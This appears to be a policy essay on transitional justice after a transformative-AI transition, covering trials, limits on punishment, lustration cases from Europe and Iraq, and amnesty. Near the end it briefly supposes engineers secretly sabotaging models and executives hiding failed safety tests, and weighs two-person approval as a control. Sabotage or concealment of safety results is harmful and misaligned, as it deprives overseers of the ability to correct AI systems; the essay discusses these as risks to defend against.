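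People harmed by AI seldom receive any remedy. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from a public register, involving many kinds of system. The party at fault made some kind of statement in 51% of them. Only 15% led to any remedy and 6% to compensation, and the company withdrew the product or feature in 4%. These figures are approximate, because a language model did most of the classifying and agreed with human coders on 87% of a test sample. The register also relies mainly on news reports, which miss private settlements. Still, builders who hold their opponents strictly to account would be applying a standard that their own industry has not met.

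### Why neither side should judge

Whether the builders or their opponents ran the new order, those in power might try hard to be fair to the other side and still fail, because they would start out believing that its central judgment had been a terrible mistake. Builders would be judging people who had tried to stop them, and opponents would be judging people they believed had gambled with their children's lives.

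Courts disqualify judges for much weaker connections. In November 1998, Britain's highest court ruled by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from extradition. It then emerged that Lord Hoffmann, who had voted with the majority, chaired a charity that belonged to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. The court set aside its decision within a month, although nobody had shown that Hoffmann was biased. A new panel later allowed the extradition on narrower grounds.

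By that standard, nobody could judge a dispute over transformative AI, because everyone alive bore the risk and everyone's future depends on the result. Under an old legal doctrine called the rule of necessity, a judge may hear a case that affects every available judge, such as a dispute about judges' pay. But some people are much less involved than others, so a judge who has never owned shares in an AI company or campaigned against one is a better choice than a founder or a protest leader.

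Mixed courts are another partial solution. After Sierra Leone's civil war, the government and the United Nations jointly set up a special court, and each appointed some of its judges. In 2003 its prosecutor charged Sam Hinga Norman, a serving minister who had led a militia on the government's side. He died before the verdict, but the court convicted two of his fellow commanders. The UN's tribunal for Rwanda convicted only people linked to the losing side, despite evidence that the winning army had also massacred civilians. The tribunal depended on Rwanda's new government for access to witnesses. A court that tried the builders would depend on them for almost everything, including the records and perhaps the computers it ran on.

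People whose side fought a government may not want its courts to run the trials afterwards. Open Global Rights' *New trends in transitional justice* reports a 2023 survey of more than 6,600 Ethiopians about trials for recent political violence. Nationally, 64% preferred Ethiopian courts and 37% an international or mixed one. In Tigray, a region that had just fought a two-year war against the government, 2% preferred Ethiopian courts and 87% an international or mixed one.

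AI systems might make consistent and tireless judges, but a defendant would want to know who had trained them. He would have less to complain about if both sides had been able to examine the system and test it on invented cases before anyone knew who the defendants would be.

### What trials have achieved

Political scientists have tried to measure whether putting officials on trial for past abuses makes later governments less brutal. Sikkink and Kim's paper, published in revised form in 2010, covers 100 countries that had become more democratic, emerged from a civil war or come into existence since 1974. In 48 of them, officials had been prosecuted for torture, killings, disappearances or political imprisonment. The researchers used an index that scores each country's abuses from 0 (none) to 8 (the most), covering 1980 to 2004.

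When a country began prosecuting, its score was 0.16 points lower at once and about 0.32 points lower after five years. Going from no years with prosecutions to 20 lowered the score by 0.34 points at first and 0.78 in the long run. The researchers compare this with 1.12 points for going from the harshest autocracy to the fullest democracy, but that figure appears to be an immediate effect, so 0.34 is probably a fairer comparison than 0.78. Prosecutions in four or more neighbouring countries seemed to help a country about as much as its own did. The researchers found no sign that trials made abuses worse during civil wars, although some critics had predicted they would.

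Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2010) disagreed, finding in *The Justice Balance* that neither trials nor amnesties improved human rights or democracy on their own. Only trials combined with amnesties did, with or without a truth commission. They argued that trials provide accountability while amnesties keep powerful people from overturning the new democracy.

All such studies have the problem that countries do not hold trials at random. A stable country with independent judges can put a general on trial more easily than a fragile one, and it would probably have become less brutal even without trials, so trials look more effective than they are. But the worst abuses also create the strongest demand for trials, so the countries that hold them may start from a worse position, which biases the results in the other direction. Sikkink and Kim tried to correct for this by predicting which countries would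 prosecute and using the predictions in place of the actual trials. The effect remained, though its size became hard to interpret.

The two teams later collaborated on *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019), which studied 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. Sixty-six of the new regimes prosecuted officials of the old one and 41 had an amnesty for them, including 28 that did both. The other 32 did neither. The researchers compared each regime with itself over time, so that permanent differences between countries could not produce the result. They also gave more weight to comparisons between regimes that were similar in their records of abuse, the independence of their courts, and other features.

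| What the new regime did | Associated change, on scales from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Ten prosecutions | Protection from torture, killing and the like improved by about 0.3 |
| Ten guilty verdicts | The same protection improved by about 0.6 |
| One more amnesty | Civil and political rights, such as free speech, improved by about 0.14 |
| For comparison, the start of a civil war | Protection from torture, killing and the like worsened by about 1.4 |

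Dancy and colleagues found no increase in mass killings in the year after prosecutions began, which people who preferred amnesties had feared most. They also found no evidence that trials and amnesties work better together. Where the combination had a measurable effect, it was slightly negative, which contradicts the 2010 result of three of the same researchers. They calculated that an overlooked factor could account for the whole effect of trials only if it explained far more about which countries prosecute than everything they had included. That is reassuring, but a reforming government might free the courts and retrain the police in the same year, and it is hard to determine statistically which of the two reduced torture.

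This group's newest work uses a database with more than 400 measures for every country from 1970 to 2020, which *Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database* (Dancy, Thoms and colleagues, 2025) describes. According to the researchers' summary for Open Global Rights, prosecutions are still associated with less repression in new or struggling democracies. In 99 countries that had been through civil war, holding ten trials was associated with a roughly 25% lower probability of renewed fighting after ten years of peace. Amnesties neither lowered that probability nor improved human rights, so the small benefit that the 2019 study found looks doubtful. However, the researchers also report that prosecutions are strongly linked with political polarisation and restrictions on civil society groups.

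Together, these studies suggest that trials of abusive officials are fairly likely to do some good but unlikely to do a great deal. They provide no evidence that trying people who merely opposed the winners does any good, since nearly all the defendants had held state power and used it to hurt people. Sikkink and Kim deliberately left out full autocracies, because a ruler there may use what looks like a human rights trial to punish his opponents. If a dominant new order tried its critics, those trials would be the kind the researchers excluded.

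The findings apply better to builders who commit crimes on the way to power or after gaining it, but only if those builders can lose power. Sikkink and Kim think trials mainly deter the next generation of officers and politicians, who see what happened to the last one and decide repression is too risky. An AI company that nobody can remove from power would have no successors to deter. The prospect of a trial may also give rulers a reason to stay in power. Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011), in *Another Follow-Up to Sikkink*, expected that dictators would be less likely to leave power if neighbouring countries had prosecuted theirs, and builders who watched a rival company's executives go to prison might also try to stay in power.

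### Punishment without a practical limit

Punishment today has limits even if nobody chooses to set them, because prisons are expensive, guards can refuse orders, and every prisoner eventually dies. Advanced AI could remove all of these limits. Machines could run prisons at little cost, medicine could keep prisoners alive for centuries, and if it becomes possible to run a human mind on a computer, a punishment could last as long as the computer kept running.

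Some people say they would want that. David Althaus and his coauthors report a survey of six countries in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They asked people whether they agreed that, if there were no hell, humanity ought to build one where everyone evil would suffer terribly and without end. Because people often agree with a dramatic statement without thinking, the researchers counted only those who gave three answers that fitted together:

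1. They agreed with the statement, choosing at least 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.
2. Asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, they chose "forever", the last of 11 options.
3. Asked what share of all people deserve unbearable pain forever, they said 1% or more.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The ranges fell to 7–11% and 16–23% when the researchers replaced the first statement with one saying that the respondent would, given the means, set up endless, unbearable pain for those who deserved it. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, so these respondents had many more people in mind than dictators like Hitler and Stalin.

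These are online samples that do not represent whole countries, and many people answered carelessly. The researchers kept 1,084 of 3,082 participants, about 180 per country on average, after dropping those who failed two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, or contradicted themselves. One reader was alarmed by a table implying that a quarter of Chinese participants thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. The researchers replied that the table included the careless participants, and that filtering them out lowered the 58% to 10%. The reader answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, more careless answers had probably passed the filter in China than in Britain or America.

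The three-answer rule gives some protection against this. Someone who clicked at random would choose 5 or more about three times in seven, "forever" one time in 11, and at least 1% almost always, so would meet all three conditions about 4% of the time. Every country scored well above that. The researchers say the headline results hardly change when no one is excluded. But a person who agrees with every statement and picks the last option on every list would always meet the conditions, and such habits may be more common in some countries than others. The differences between countries are therefore less certain than the finding that a noticeable minority in all six gave these answers. Giving these answers in a paid survey is also weak evidence that someone would actually torture people.

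Bauer and Poama's experiment suggests that most people want something else from punishment. They gave about 900 online participants a story modelled on Moore's thought experiment. A man beats and rapes a woman. A head injury then makes it practically impossible for him to reoffend, and his sentence will not affect other offenders. He gets ten years in prison. Participants read that he was very happy there, very unhappy, or neither. Some read that he wrote apology letters to the woman and asked to work for a group that helps victims, and others read that he did neither. Everyone then rated how far justice had been done, from 0 to 10.

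Ratings were 0.56 points higher when the man was unhappy instead of happy, and 1.17 points higher when he tried to make amends. Repentance therefore seemed to count for about twice as much as suffering, though the text about amends was longer and more vivid, which may explain part of the difference. When participants ranked the aims of punishment, 34% put preventing crime first, 27% rehabilitation, and 24% giving offenders what they deserve. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether criminals deserve to suffer even if it does no good, 70% scored above the midpoint. These results are compatible because many people think offenders deserve some suffering without thinking it is the main point of punishment. The experiment did not give participants the option of asking for eternal suffering.

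Proportionality, the principle that the punishment should fit the crime, rules out eternal punishment for any finite wrong. If a murder deserves 20 years, a million murders deserve 20 million years, which is still finite. But proportionality alone permits monstrous sentences when many lives are at stake. An executive who took a 10% risk of killing eight billion people caused 800 million deaths in expectation, and the same arithmetic would give her 16 billion years, longer than the age of the universe.

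Many legal systems set an absolute cap on punishment so that it doesn't keep growing with the number of victims. In 2007 a Spanish court sentenced two of the men behind the Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people, to more than 42,000 years each. Spanish law limited the time they could serve to 40 years. The court could therefore condemn every killing in its sentence without adding to the men's time in prison for each one.

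The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Vinter v. United Kingdom* (2013). Three British murderers were serving life sentences with no prospect of release unless they were dying or seriously incapacitated. The court ruled by 16 votes to one that this was inhuman or degrading punishment. It said that the reasons for keeping someone in prison, which include punishment, deterrence, public protection and rehabilitation, can change over the years, and that only a review can show whether any still apply. It found that international practice favoured a review within 25 years, and that prisoners had a right to know from the start what they would have to do to earn release. It did not say that the three men should go free. Four years later the court accepted that British law, as British judges had by then explained it, provided an adequate review.

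If people lived for a thousand years, a life sentence without review would be far harsher than the judges in *Vinter* had in mind. Their reasoning would also apply sooner, because where AI had made a prisoner harmless and crime rare, public protection and deterrence would almost at once stop being reasons to keep the prisoner in prison. The new order would then have to justify each further year solely as deserved punishment or as condemnation of the crime.

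A new order could adopt both of these limits, a cap on every sentence and a review that can end in release. It could also rule out any punishment that it could not stop and compensate for if the conviction proved mistaken. Builders and opponents share an interest in agreeing on such limits while neither knows who will be on trial. Afterwards, the stronger side could ignore a written rule, so the limits would be safer if the AI systems that guard prisoners had been trained to refuse orders that violate those limits.

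## Barring people from office

A new order could leave its former opponents free but keep them out of power. Barring someone from a post looks milder than prison and seems to need less proof, because the government only has to argue that it can't trust the person with a particular job. Governments in much of Europe have used this reasoning since 1989 for lustration, the screening of officials for their past. Their programmes differed widely in what could disqualify someone from a post.

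### Three ways to screen officials

In October 1991, Czechoslovakia passed a law that barred whole categories of people from certain posts, including officers and registered informers of the StB (the communist secret police), party secretaries from the district level up, and members of the party's armed militia. Anyone who held or wanted one of these posts had to ask the interior ministry for a certificate, and clerks looked up the name in the StB's registers. If the certificate came back positive, the employer had to dismiss the person or move them to a post the law did not cover. Nobody had to show that an informer had hurt anyone, and confessing made no difference.

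Poland's 1997 law penalised only lying. People who held or sought covered posts declared whether they had knowingly worked for or helped the communist security services between 1944 and 1990. Those who admitted it could keep their posts, but the state published the admission, and voters or superiors could act on it. The Commissioner for the Public Interest checked the declarations against the files and took suspected liars to court. An advocate who lost such a case could not practise for ten years, as the European Court of Human Rights records in *Górny v. Poland*.

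Hungary's 1994 law relied on the threat of exposure. Panels of judges looked for evidence that senior officials had informed for the domestic branch of the secret police, received its reports, or served in the militias that helped crush the 1956 uprising. If a panel found any, it told the official privately and invited him to resign. The finding stayed secret unless he refused, in which case the panel published it but he could stay in office.

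| | Czechoslovakia, 1991 | Poland, 1997 | Hungary, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts covered | Senior posts in the civil service, army, police, courts, state media and state firms, but not seats in parliament | President, members of parliament, ministers, judges, prosecutors and, later, advocates | Members of parliament, ministers and other senior officials |
| Scale | About 400,000 certificates by the early 2000s, of which 2–5% were positive, depending on the count | More than 20,000 declarations, with a few hundred admissions | About 10,000 posts at first, cut to several hundred in 1996 |
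| Length of ban | Until the end of 1996, later extended without an end date | Ten years, for lying | None |
| Appeal | To the courts | To a second panel of the same court, then the Supreme Court | To a court, before publication |

The percentages for Czechoslovakia probably understate the law's effect, since people who expected a positive certificate had good reason not to apply. Slovakia hardly enforced the law after the country split in 1993, and let it lapse.

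The Hungarian system worked only on officials who felt shame or feared the voters. In 1997 a panel found that the prime minister, Gyula Horn, had served in one of the 1956 militias and later received secret-police reports. He stayed in office until he lost the next election. In 2002 a newspaper revealed that another prime minister, Péter Medgyessy, had been a counter-intelligence officer. The law did not cover that branch of the secret police, and he stayed in office for two more years.

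### What the files got wrong

All three systems depended on records that secret policemen had kept for their own purposes. StB officers had targets for recruiting informers, and they could register someone as a "candidate" for collaboration before approaching that person. The 1991 law put these candidates under suspicion too. In November 1992 the Czechoslovak Constitutional Court left most of the law standing but struck out that category, because being listed as a candidate did not show that a person had knowingly helped the StB. Some candidates had probably never known that the StB was interested in them.

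Jan Kavan had spent years in London smuggling banned books into Czechoslovakia. In March 1991 a parliamentary commission named him as a collaborator with the StB, the communist secret police, because he had met an official of the Czechoslovak embassy around 1970. Kavan said he had not known that the man worked for the StB. He needed almost five years to clear his name in court, and in 1998 he became foreign minister. Kavan at least got a hearing. When an anti-communist newspaper printed well over 100,000 names from the StB's registers in 1992, the people listed had to go to court themselves to contest it.

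Gaps in the files can also lead to collaborators being cleared. In 2000 a Polish court accepted the declaration of Lech Wałęsa, the former president and leader of the Solidarity trade union, that he had not collaborated. In 2016 the widow of a communist interior minister produced a file from her house, and handwriting experts concluded that Wałęsa had signed an agreement to inform in the early 1970s. Wałęsa says the documents are forgeries. In Czechoslovakia, StB officers destroyed many files in December 1989 but left the registers, so an entry could survive without the papers that could confirm or refute it.

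### When AI can read everything

A new order would have far better records than the StB did. People now type much of what they once said aloud in private, using messaging apps, email and AI assistants, and companies store the text. An AI system could read all of these records for a whole country and list everyone in them who had ever opposed AI, with quotations.

This might help someone in Kavan's position. A search that found the accusation could also find a diary entry or letter to a friend that explained it. The same search could cover builders as easily as opponents, and might reveal an executive who joked about a failed safety test.

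But even an accurate system makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of one million once planned to sabotage a data center, and the system flags 99% of them and 1% of everybody else. It flags 990 planners and 9,990 innocent people, so about 91% of the people flagged are innocent. Investigators could still use the results as leads. But a ministry that issued certificates directly from them, as the clerks in Prague did from the StB's registers, would mostly dismiss innocent people.

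A search for something as common as critical remarks about AI would find a large share of the population. Almost two-thirds of American adults told pollsters in 2026 that AI was developing too fast. A new order couldn't bar them all, and officials could choose whom to pursue among people who had all said much the same thing.

The Polish design would also work less well. A former informer knows whether he signed an agreement with the secret police, but hardly anyone would remember whether they had ever, in twenty years of messages, called for AI companies to be shut down. A machine that checked each answer against a complete archive would find many false declarations by people who had forgotten. A fair question would have to be about something a person could not forget, such as breaking into a laboratory.

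The new order would also control the archive, and AI can forge a convincing exchange of messages in seconds. An accused person would therefore need some way to prove that a message was not theirs. Copies that independent bodies held from before anyone knew who would win would help more than the new order's promise not to forge evidence.

### Limits from Strasbourg

In 1996 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation of states to which the Strasbourg court belongs, tried to set common standards. Its Resolution 1096 accepts lustration if the authorities prove guilt in each case and the accused have a right to defend themselves and appeal to a court. The purpose must be to protect the new democracy, not to take revenge.

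The guidelines that accompany the resolution are stricter. They limit bans to five years, and to posts in which the person would pose a significant danger to human rights or democracy. They exempt elected offices, because voters may choose whom they like, and generally exempt private firms. They also rule out lustration merely for personal opinions, or for belonging to an organisation that was legal at the time. The guidelines don't bind governments, but the European Court of Human Rights often refers to them.

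The judges first examined the Polish system in the case of Tadeusz Matyjek, a member of parliament who had declared he was not a collaborator. According to VOA's *Europe's Court Rules Against Poland in Politician's Case*, he said his contacts with security officers had been private, but he could not prove it and left parliament in 2000. The law gave the Commissioner full access to the old documents, according to extracts in the legal database Lexploria, but Matyjek could read his classified file only in the court's secret registry and could not take his notes away.

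In *Case of Matyjek v. Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found that Matyjek had not had a fair trial. It applied the standards of a criminal case because lying in an official declaration resembles perjury. According to a summary by Human Rights House, a network of rights organisations, the secrecy and the Commissioner's privileges made it practically impossible for Matyjek to meet the burden of proof. The judges did not condemn lustration itself and awarded him no damages.

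Ukraine's programme failed for a more basic reason. Its Government Cleansing Act took effect on October 16, 2014, eight months after protests drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power. It covered people who had held senior posts under him for at least a year, the news agency UNIAN reported, and barred them from public service for ten years. It also covered former Communist Party officials. One of them, the deputy head of a rural district's agriculture department, lost his job because of a party post he had held before 1991.

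He and four other civil servants complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for them unanimously, according to Ukrinform's *Lustration violated rights of Ukrainian officials*. In *Polyakh v. Ukraine* (2019) the judges accepted that Ukraine had reason to reform its civil service but found the measures too broad. The law took no account of what each person had done, or whether they had played any part in Yanukovych's abuses. One applicant had lost his post for filing a form late. According to the Council of Europe's notes on the judgment, dismissal without evidence of specific misconduct was not "necessary in a democratic society".

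Three of the five had also waited more than four and a half years for Ukrainian courts to decide their cases. Each of the five received €5,000. The first deputy head of the Treasury had lost his post on the day the law took effect. More than ten years later, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) was still dealing with how long his reinstatement case had taken. A right of appeal is much less useful if the ban ends before the appeal is decided.

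In 2004 the court ruled against Lithuania for barring former KGB officers from a wide range of private jobs as well as public ones. But in 2006 it let Latvia bar Tatjana Ždanoka from standing for parliament. She had remained active in the Communist Party after it supported an attempted coup in January 1991, during the country's move to independence. The court decided by 13 votes to four and told Latvia to keep the ban under review. It upheld the ban again in 2024.

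Ždanoka's case may be the closest to that of an opponent of AI, because Latvia barred her for resisting the new order, while the other people barred had served an old one. But her party had backed an attempt to take power by force, which a movement campaigning for a moratorium through elections has not done.

### What lustration does to trust

Governments usually defend lustration by saying that citizens will not trust a state full of the old regime's people. Roman David's *Lustration and Transitional Justice* (2011) describes an experiment that tested this claim in national surveys of about 3,000 Czechs, Hungarians and Poles. Respondents read about an invented official with a secret-police past. David randomly varied whether the government had dismissed the official, whether somebody had exposed him, and whether he had confessed.

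People trusted the government more if it had dismissed the man. Confession also raised their trust, but by less, and exposure made no clear difference. Confession also made people think better of the man himself. These results somewhat support the Polish design over the Hungarian one. Still, respondents were judging one fictional official who had a secret to confess. A woman who organised a public referendum against AI has no such secret, so asking her to confess would amount to asking her to renounce an opinion.

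Cynthia Horne's *Building Trust and Democracy* (2017) examines real programmes by comparing 12 post-communist countries between 1989 and 2012. Trust in public institutions was higher where lustration was broad and compulsory. Trust between ordinary people was no higher, and revelations about neighbours and colleagues may have damaged it. Countries that screened thoroughly, such as the Czech Republic and the Baltic states, were also reforming their courts and preparing to join the European Union. Horne tried to account for these differences, but with only 12 countries it is hard to tell how much of the trust came from lustration.

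Monika Nalepa's *After Authoritarianism* (2022) offers the most useful explanation of when lustration works. Nalepa separates the exposure of secret collaborators from purges, in which a new government dismisses people who worked for the old regime openly. The argument about secret collaborators goes like this:

1. A politician who once informed for the secret police wants to hide it.
2. Somebody else, often a former officer, knows and may have the file.
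3. That person can demand favours in return for silence.
4. The politician then serves the blackmailer instead of the voters.
5. If the state publishes the truth, the blackmailer has nothing left to sell.

An official whose past is already known can't be blackmailed over it, so dismissing him prevents no blackmail, and the state loses his expertise. Nalepa tests this theory on a worldwide dataset of purges and measures that expose secrets. She finds that exposing secrets tends to improve the quality of democracy, while the benefits of purges are much less certain.

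On this reasoning, barring most opponents of AI would achieve little. They signed letters, marched and voted in public, so nobody could blackmail them by threatening to reveal their opposition. The exception would be people who signed under another name, if the new order made having signed dangerous. The argument applies better to people whose role is secret. A regulator who had taken money from an AI company, or an engineer who had secretly sabotaged a model, would be open to blackmail for years.

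### De-Baathification

The best-known case of overreach is Iraq. On May 16, 2003, five weeks after American troops took Baghdad, the head of the occupation authority, Paul Bremer, dismissed members of the Baath Party's top four ranks from public jobs and barred them from returning. Party members of any rank also lost their jobs if they worked in the top three layers of management in a ministry, state company, university or hospital. Bremer could grant exceptions to people after they had been dismissed.

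Nobody kept a reliable count of the people who lost their jobs, but estimates run from about 20,000 to 100,000, including thousands of schoolteachers. Under Saddam Hussein, many people had joined the Baath Party because they had to in order to study or win promotion, so membership was weak evidence of what they believed or had done. Ministries lost many of the people who knew how to run them while looters were still stripping the buildings.

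Bremer soon handed the programme to a commission of Iraqi politicians. Its head, Ahmed Chalabi, was a returned exile competing for power with some of the people he could exclude. By April 2004 Bremer had conceded that the policy had been badly applied and let many teachers return. The policy continued under new names. In early 2010, weeks before a national election, a successor body barred about 500 candidates, including prominent Sunni politicians.

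How much harm the policy did is still disputed. Critics say it drove experienced and newly unemployed men into the insurgency and persuaded Sunni Arabs that the new state was against them. Some former officers later held high rank in Islamic State. But a week after the first order, Bremer also dissolved the army, which had employed about 400,000 men, and the effects of the two decisions are almost impossible to separate. Some historians think that many of those officers had turned to militant Islam earlier and for other reasons. Bremer argues that leaving senior Baathists in place would have provoked the Shia and Kurdish majority, which had suffered most under Saddam.

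That defence is reasonable for the party's leaders but doesn't explain why a headmaster had to be dismissed. Iraq's programme would have failed the test in *Polyakh*, since officials inferred danger from rank and considered individuals only afterwards, if at all. An AI-based order could make the same mistake with the people it needed most. Many who understand how advanced AI fails have signed statements against its rapid development, and a ban on signers would remove them from the agency responsible for detecting the next failure.

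### Serbia and the Czech Republic in 2026

Serbia will soon have to choose how to bar people from office. On October 25, 2026, after nearly two years of protests over a collapsed railway station canopy that killed 16 people, a list that grew out of the student movement won 53.01% of the vote. Its nearest rival, United Serbia, won 38.98%, according to 021.rs' *RIK objavio konačne rezultate izbora* (2026). Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Republička izborna komisija proglasila konačne rezultate izbora u Srbiji* reports that the students' list has 140 of the 250 seats. That is enough to pass an ordinary law without allies. The new parliament first met on November 17, according to Euronews' *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic vote ousted Vučić* (2026).

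Lustration was the second of the 11 points in the list's programme. The programme, as quoted in *Šta je lustracija i gde je primenjena* (Radenković Jeremić, 2026), promised to hold to account officials who abused their position, became corrupt, or violated human rights, the constitution or the law. It did not include a procedure for doing this. President Aleksandar Vučić had said in January that the students wanted to persecute opponents and ban people they could not beat. A student speaker said lustration would protect against repeated abuses and denied that it was revenge.

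Serbia already had a lustration law, from 2003 to 2013, but never applied it because the commission meant to examine people's conduct never started work. The political scientist Andrej Ševo told Radenković Jeremić that political will was missing and that some state agencies disobeyed or obstructed the government. Vukajlović (2026) also recalled earlier failed initiatives in *Kako bi izgledala lustracija po planu Studentske liste*. Five days after the election, Petrović (2026) asked in *Za Vučića i njegove ljude ovo bi bilo kobno* whether Serbia would revive the 2003 law.

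The winners have since repeated the promise. Their anti-corruption plan of November 6 includes lustration of those responsible for abuses and lawbreaking (*Studentska lista predstavila plan za borbu protiv korupcije*, 2026). Five days later they said they would reinstate workers who had lost their jobs over the previous two years for supporting the protests, and would review recent public hiring, which they thought was meant to obstruct the change of government (*Studentska lista najavljuje departizaciju javnog sektora, proveru zapošljavanja i pripremu novog zakona*, 2026). On December 3, before the new government was formed, they again promised to investigate party-based hiring (*Studentska lista najavljuje ispitivanje partijskog zapošljavanja nakon formiranja nove Vlade*, 2026).

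The lustration wording is promising because it concerns what officials did. The review of hiring is riskier. It is fair to remove a director who got the post through the party and can't do the job, but a cleaner who joined the party because the school hired only members is in much the same position as an Iraqi teacher. Reinstatement is easier to defend, and a new order could copy it. If AI companies had dismissed researchers for raising honest concerns about safety, giving them their jobs back would repair a wrong and harm few people.

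The Czech dispute is about a law that was meant to last five years. Ministers have not needed a lustration certificate since 2015, although their senior civil servants still do. On November 13, 2026, the opposition party TOP 09 presented a bill to require one again from ministers and their deputies, starting on January 1, 2028. Domácí Politika's *Lustrace i pro ministry. TOP 09 míří novelou na Klempíře* (2026) quotes the party's chairman, Matěj Ondřej Havel, complaining that the higher the office, the lower the demands on its holder's past. Domácí Politika's *Lustrace a prověrky pro ministry slibuje Šarapatka v boji o Senát* (2026) reports that one of the party's Senate candidates campaigned on the same idea in September, in a speech aimed at the prime minister; he lost the election.

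Havel says the bill is not aimed at anyone, but he named the culture minister, Oto Klempíř, and said archive documents show that Klempíř worked with the StB. The StB also registered Prime Minister Andrej Babiš under the name Bureš, though Babiš has long denied collaborating. The bill needs votes from the governing coalition, whose ministers it would affect, and a similar government bill from 2022 was never debated.

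Havel has a point about consistency, since it makes no sense to screen a department head and exempt the minister who gives the orders. But anyone who was 18 when communism fell is now about 55, and it's hard to argue that contact with a police force abolished in 1990 still endangers Czech democracy. If voters ought to know about such contact, the state could publish its findings about ministers and let voters decide, as Hungary's panels did when an official refused to resign. The bill also gives reason to be wary of temporary bans, since politicians still find this one useful against each other after 35 years.

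### A rule for posts that control AI

If a new order proposed to keep former opponents of AI out of posts that control it, some version of the rule would be sensible. The few people in those posts could change an advanced system's goals, copy its weights or switch off its safeguards, and one saboteur among them could do enormous damage. But the rule has to be based on whether someone is dangerous now, and a past opinion is poor evidence of that.

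Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 qualified people apply for such posts and 1,000 of them once signed a petition against AI. One signer in 1,000 would commit sabotage, compared with one in 5,000 of the other applicants. The pool would then contain 2.8 saboteurs on average, one of them a signer. Banning signers would turn away 999 harmless applicants and still leave 1.8 saboteurs, even though signers are five times as dangerous as the others. Requiring two people to approve every important change would, if it stopped nine attempts in ten, reduce the danger to the equivalent of 0.28 saboteurs without excluding anyone. The ban would look good only if signers were far more dangerous than everyone else.

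A sincere opponent might be more dangerous than assumed above. Someone who still believes that the system will kill everyone has a strong motive to wreck it from the inside, but also a motive to look hard for faults and report them, which is a safety inspector's job. We can't tell from her opinion alone which she would do, but we might be able to tell from her record or from what she now says she would do with access.

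The Strasbourg cases and the 1996 guidelines suggest what a new order should have to establish before it barred anyone:

1. The post would let its holder cause serious harm.
2. This person did something specific, such as sabotage, theft of weights or deliberate deception.
3. There is reason to think they would do it again.
4. Ordinary safeguards, such as a second person's approval, would not be enough.

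The person should see the evidence, including any AI system's reasons for suspecting them, and a court should decide the case quickly. The ban should end after a fixed period, at most five years if the new order follows the guidelines, unless the authorities can prove again that the person is a danger.

The engineer who secretly corrupted a training run meets the first two conditions and quite possibly all four. The authorities could bar him from working on training systems, but hardly from teaching mathematics. The campaigner who won a referendum for a moratorium fails the second condition, because she did nothing wrong. A minister may still prefer to appoint somebody else, but a law that disqualified the campaigner from every such post would resemble the oath that Missouri demanded after the Civil War. An executive who hid a failed safety test meets the second condition as clearly as the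 engineer does, so a rule that covered only opponents would fail to bar some of the most dangerous applicants.

"Control" also needs a narrow definition. If AI ran hospitals, power grids and schools, almost any job might involve some control over it, and a ban meant for a few hundred posts could shut people out of most of the economy, as Lithuania's did on a smaller scale. Limiting the ban to a list of posts that can change a system's goals, weights or safeguards would prevent that. The list should not include seats in a legislature, even one that supervises the AI, because the guidelines leave elected office to the voters, many of whom may share the opponents' doubts.

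## Amnesty and who pays for it

A new order might grant an amnesty for past offences. Rulers have done so for millennia, according to Shaw and Mallinder's *Amnesty in International Relations*. Most opponents of AI would not need one, because nobody could charge them with anything. It would matter to saboteurs, leakers and protesters who blocked a gate, and to any builder who broke the law on the way to power.

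### Pardon, amnesty and self-amnesty

A pardon is normally granted by a president or monarch and forgives one person's punishment after a conviction. An amnesty is normally passed by a parliament and covers a whole class of offences, tried or untried. The two overlap. Carter's pardon of the draft resisters was in effect an amnesty, because it covered thousands of men whom no court had tried.

A general amnesty covers all offences connected with a conflict. A limited one leaves out certain crimes or people, or sets conditions, as South Africa did when it required applicants to disclose what they had done. A self-amnesty can be general or limited, because the term refers only to who grants it.

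A government that grants an amnesty is often forgiving wrongs done to other people, unlike a bank that forgives a loan and loses its own money. If a saboteur wrecks a ministry's computers, the ministry can fairly decide to forgive him. But if he also cuts the power to a hospital and a patient dies, an amnesty takes away the family's chance to have their case heard in court.

| Kind of amnesty | What it gives up | Who bears most of the cost |
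|---|---|---|
| General | Every prosecution, including those for the worst crimes | Victims of the worst crimes |
| Limited | Prosecutions for lesser offences, or of people who meet the conditions | Victims of the lesser offences |
| Self-amnesty | Prosecutions of the people who grant it | Their victims, and anyone whom the fear of a trial would have protected |

Jeffery's *Negotiating Peace* points out that amnesties sometimes block civil cases as well as criminal ones. A victim's family that can still sue, or that receives compensation from public funds, has lost much less than one that gets nothing. A new order made rich by AI could easily afford compensation, but a family could receive it without learning who was responsible for the harm.

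### Athens in 403 BCE

Sparta captured Athens in 404 BCE and put the Thirty in charge, as Livius' *Aristotle on the Thirty* recounts. They killed about 1,500 people in less than a year and seized much property. Exiled democrats then took the port of Piraeus and were winning the fighting until a Spartan king arrived with an army and helped the two sides agree terms. The orator Andocides, in the Perseus Digital Library's translation, told the democrats that they had let bygones be bygones "in spite of the opportunity for revenge" because the safety of Athens mattered more to them than settling private scores.

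The settlement had four main parts:

1. Supporters of the Thirty could move to Eleusis, a town some 20 kilometres away, and keep their property. They could not hold office in Athens while they lived there.
2. Citizens swore not to "recall past wrongs" against one another, which in practice meant not taking them to court.
3. The oath did not protect the Thirty, the ten men who replaced them, the Eleven (who ran the prison and the executions), or the ten governors of Piraeus. But any of these men could regain its protection by submitting to an audit, the review that Athenian officials ordinarily faced at the end of their term.
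4. A person who had killed somebody with his own hands could still stand trial for homicide.

The settlement therefore excluded about 60 office-holders at most, and even they could be included if they passed an audit. Rhinon, one of the ten who replaced the Thirty, passed his, and the Athenians soon elected him general. The men who had governed the city appeared before a panel of property owners, who were likely to be more sympathetic than the returning exiles. Lysias, whose brother the Thirty had killed, wrote a speech against one of their surviving members, perhaps for such an audit, but the verdict is unknown.

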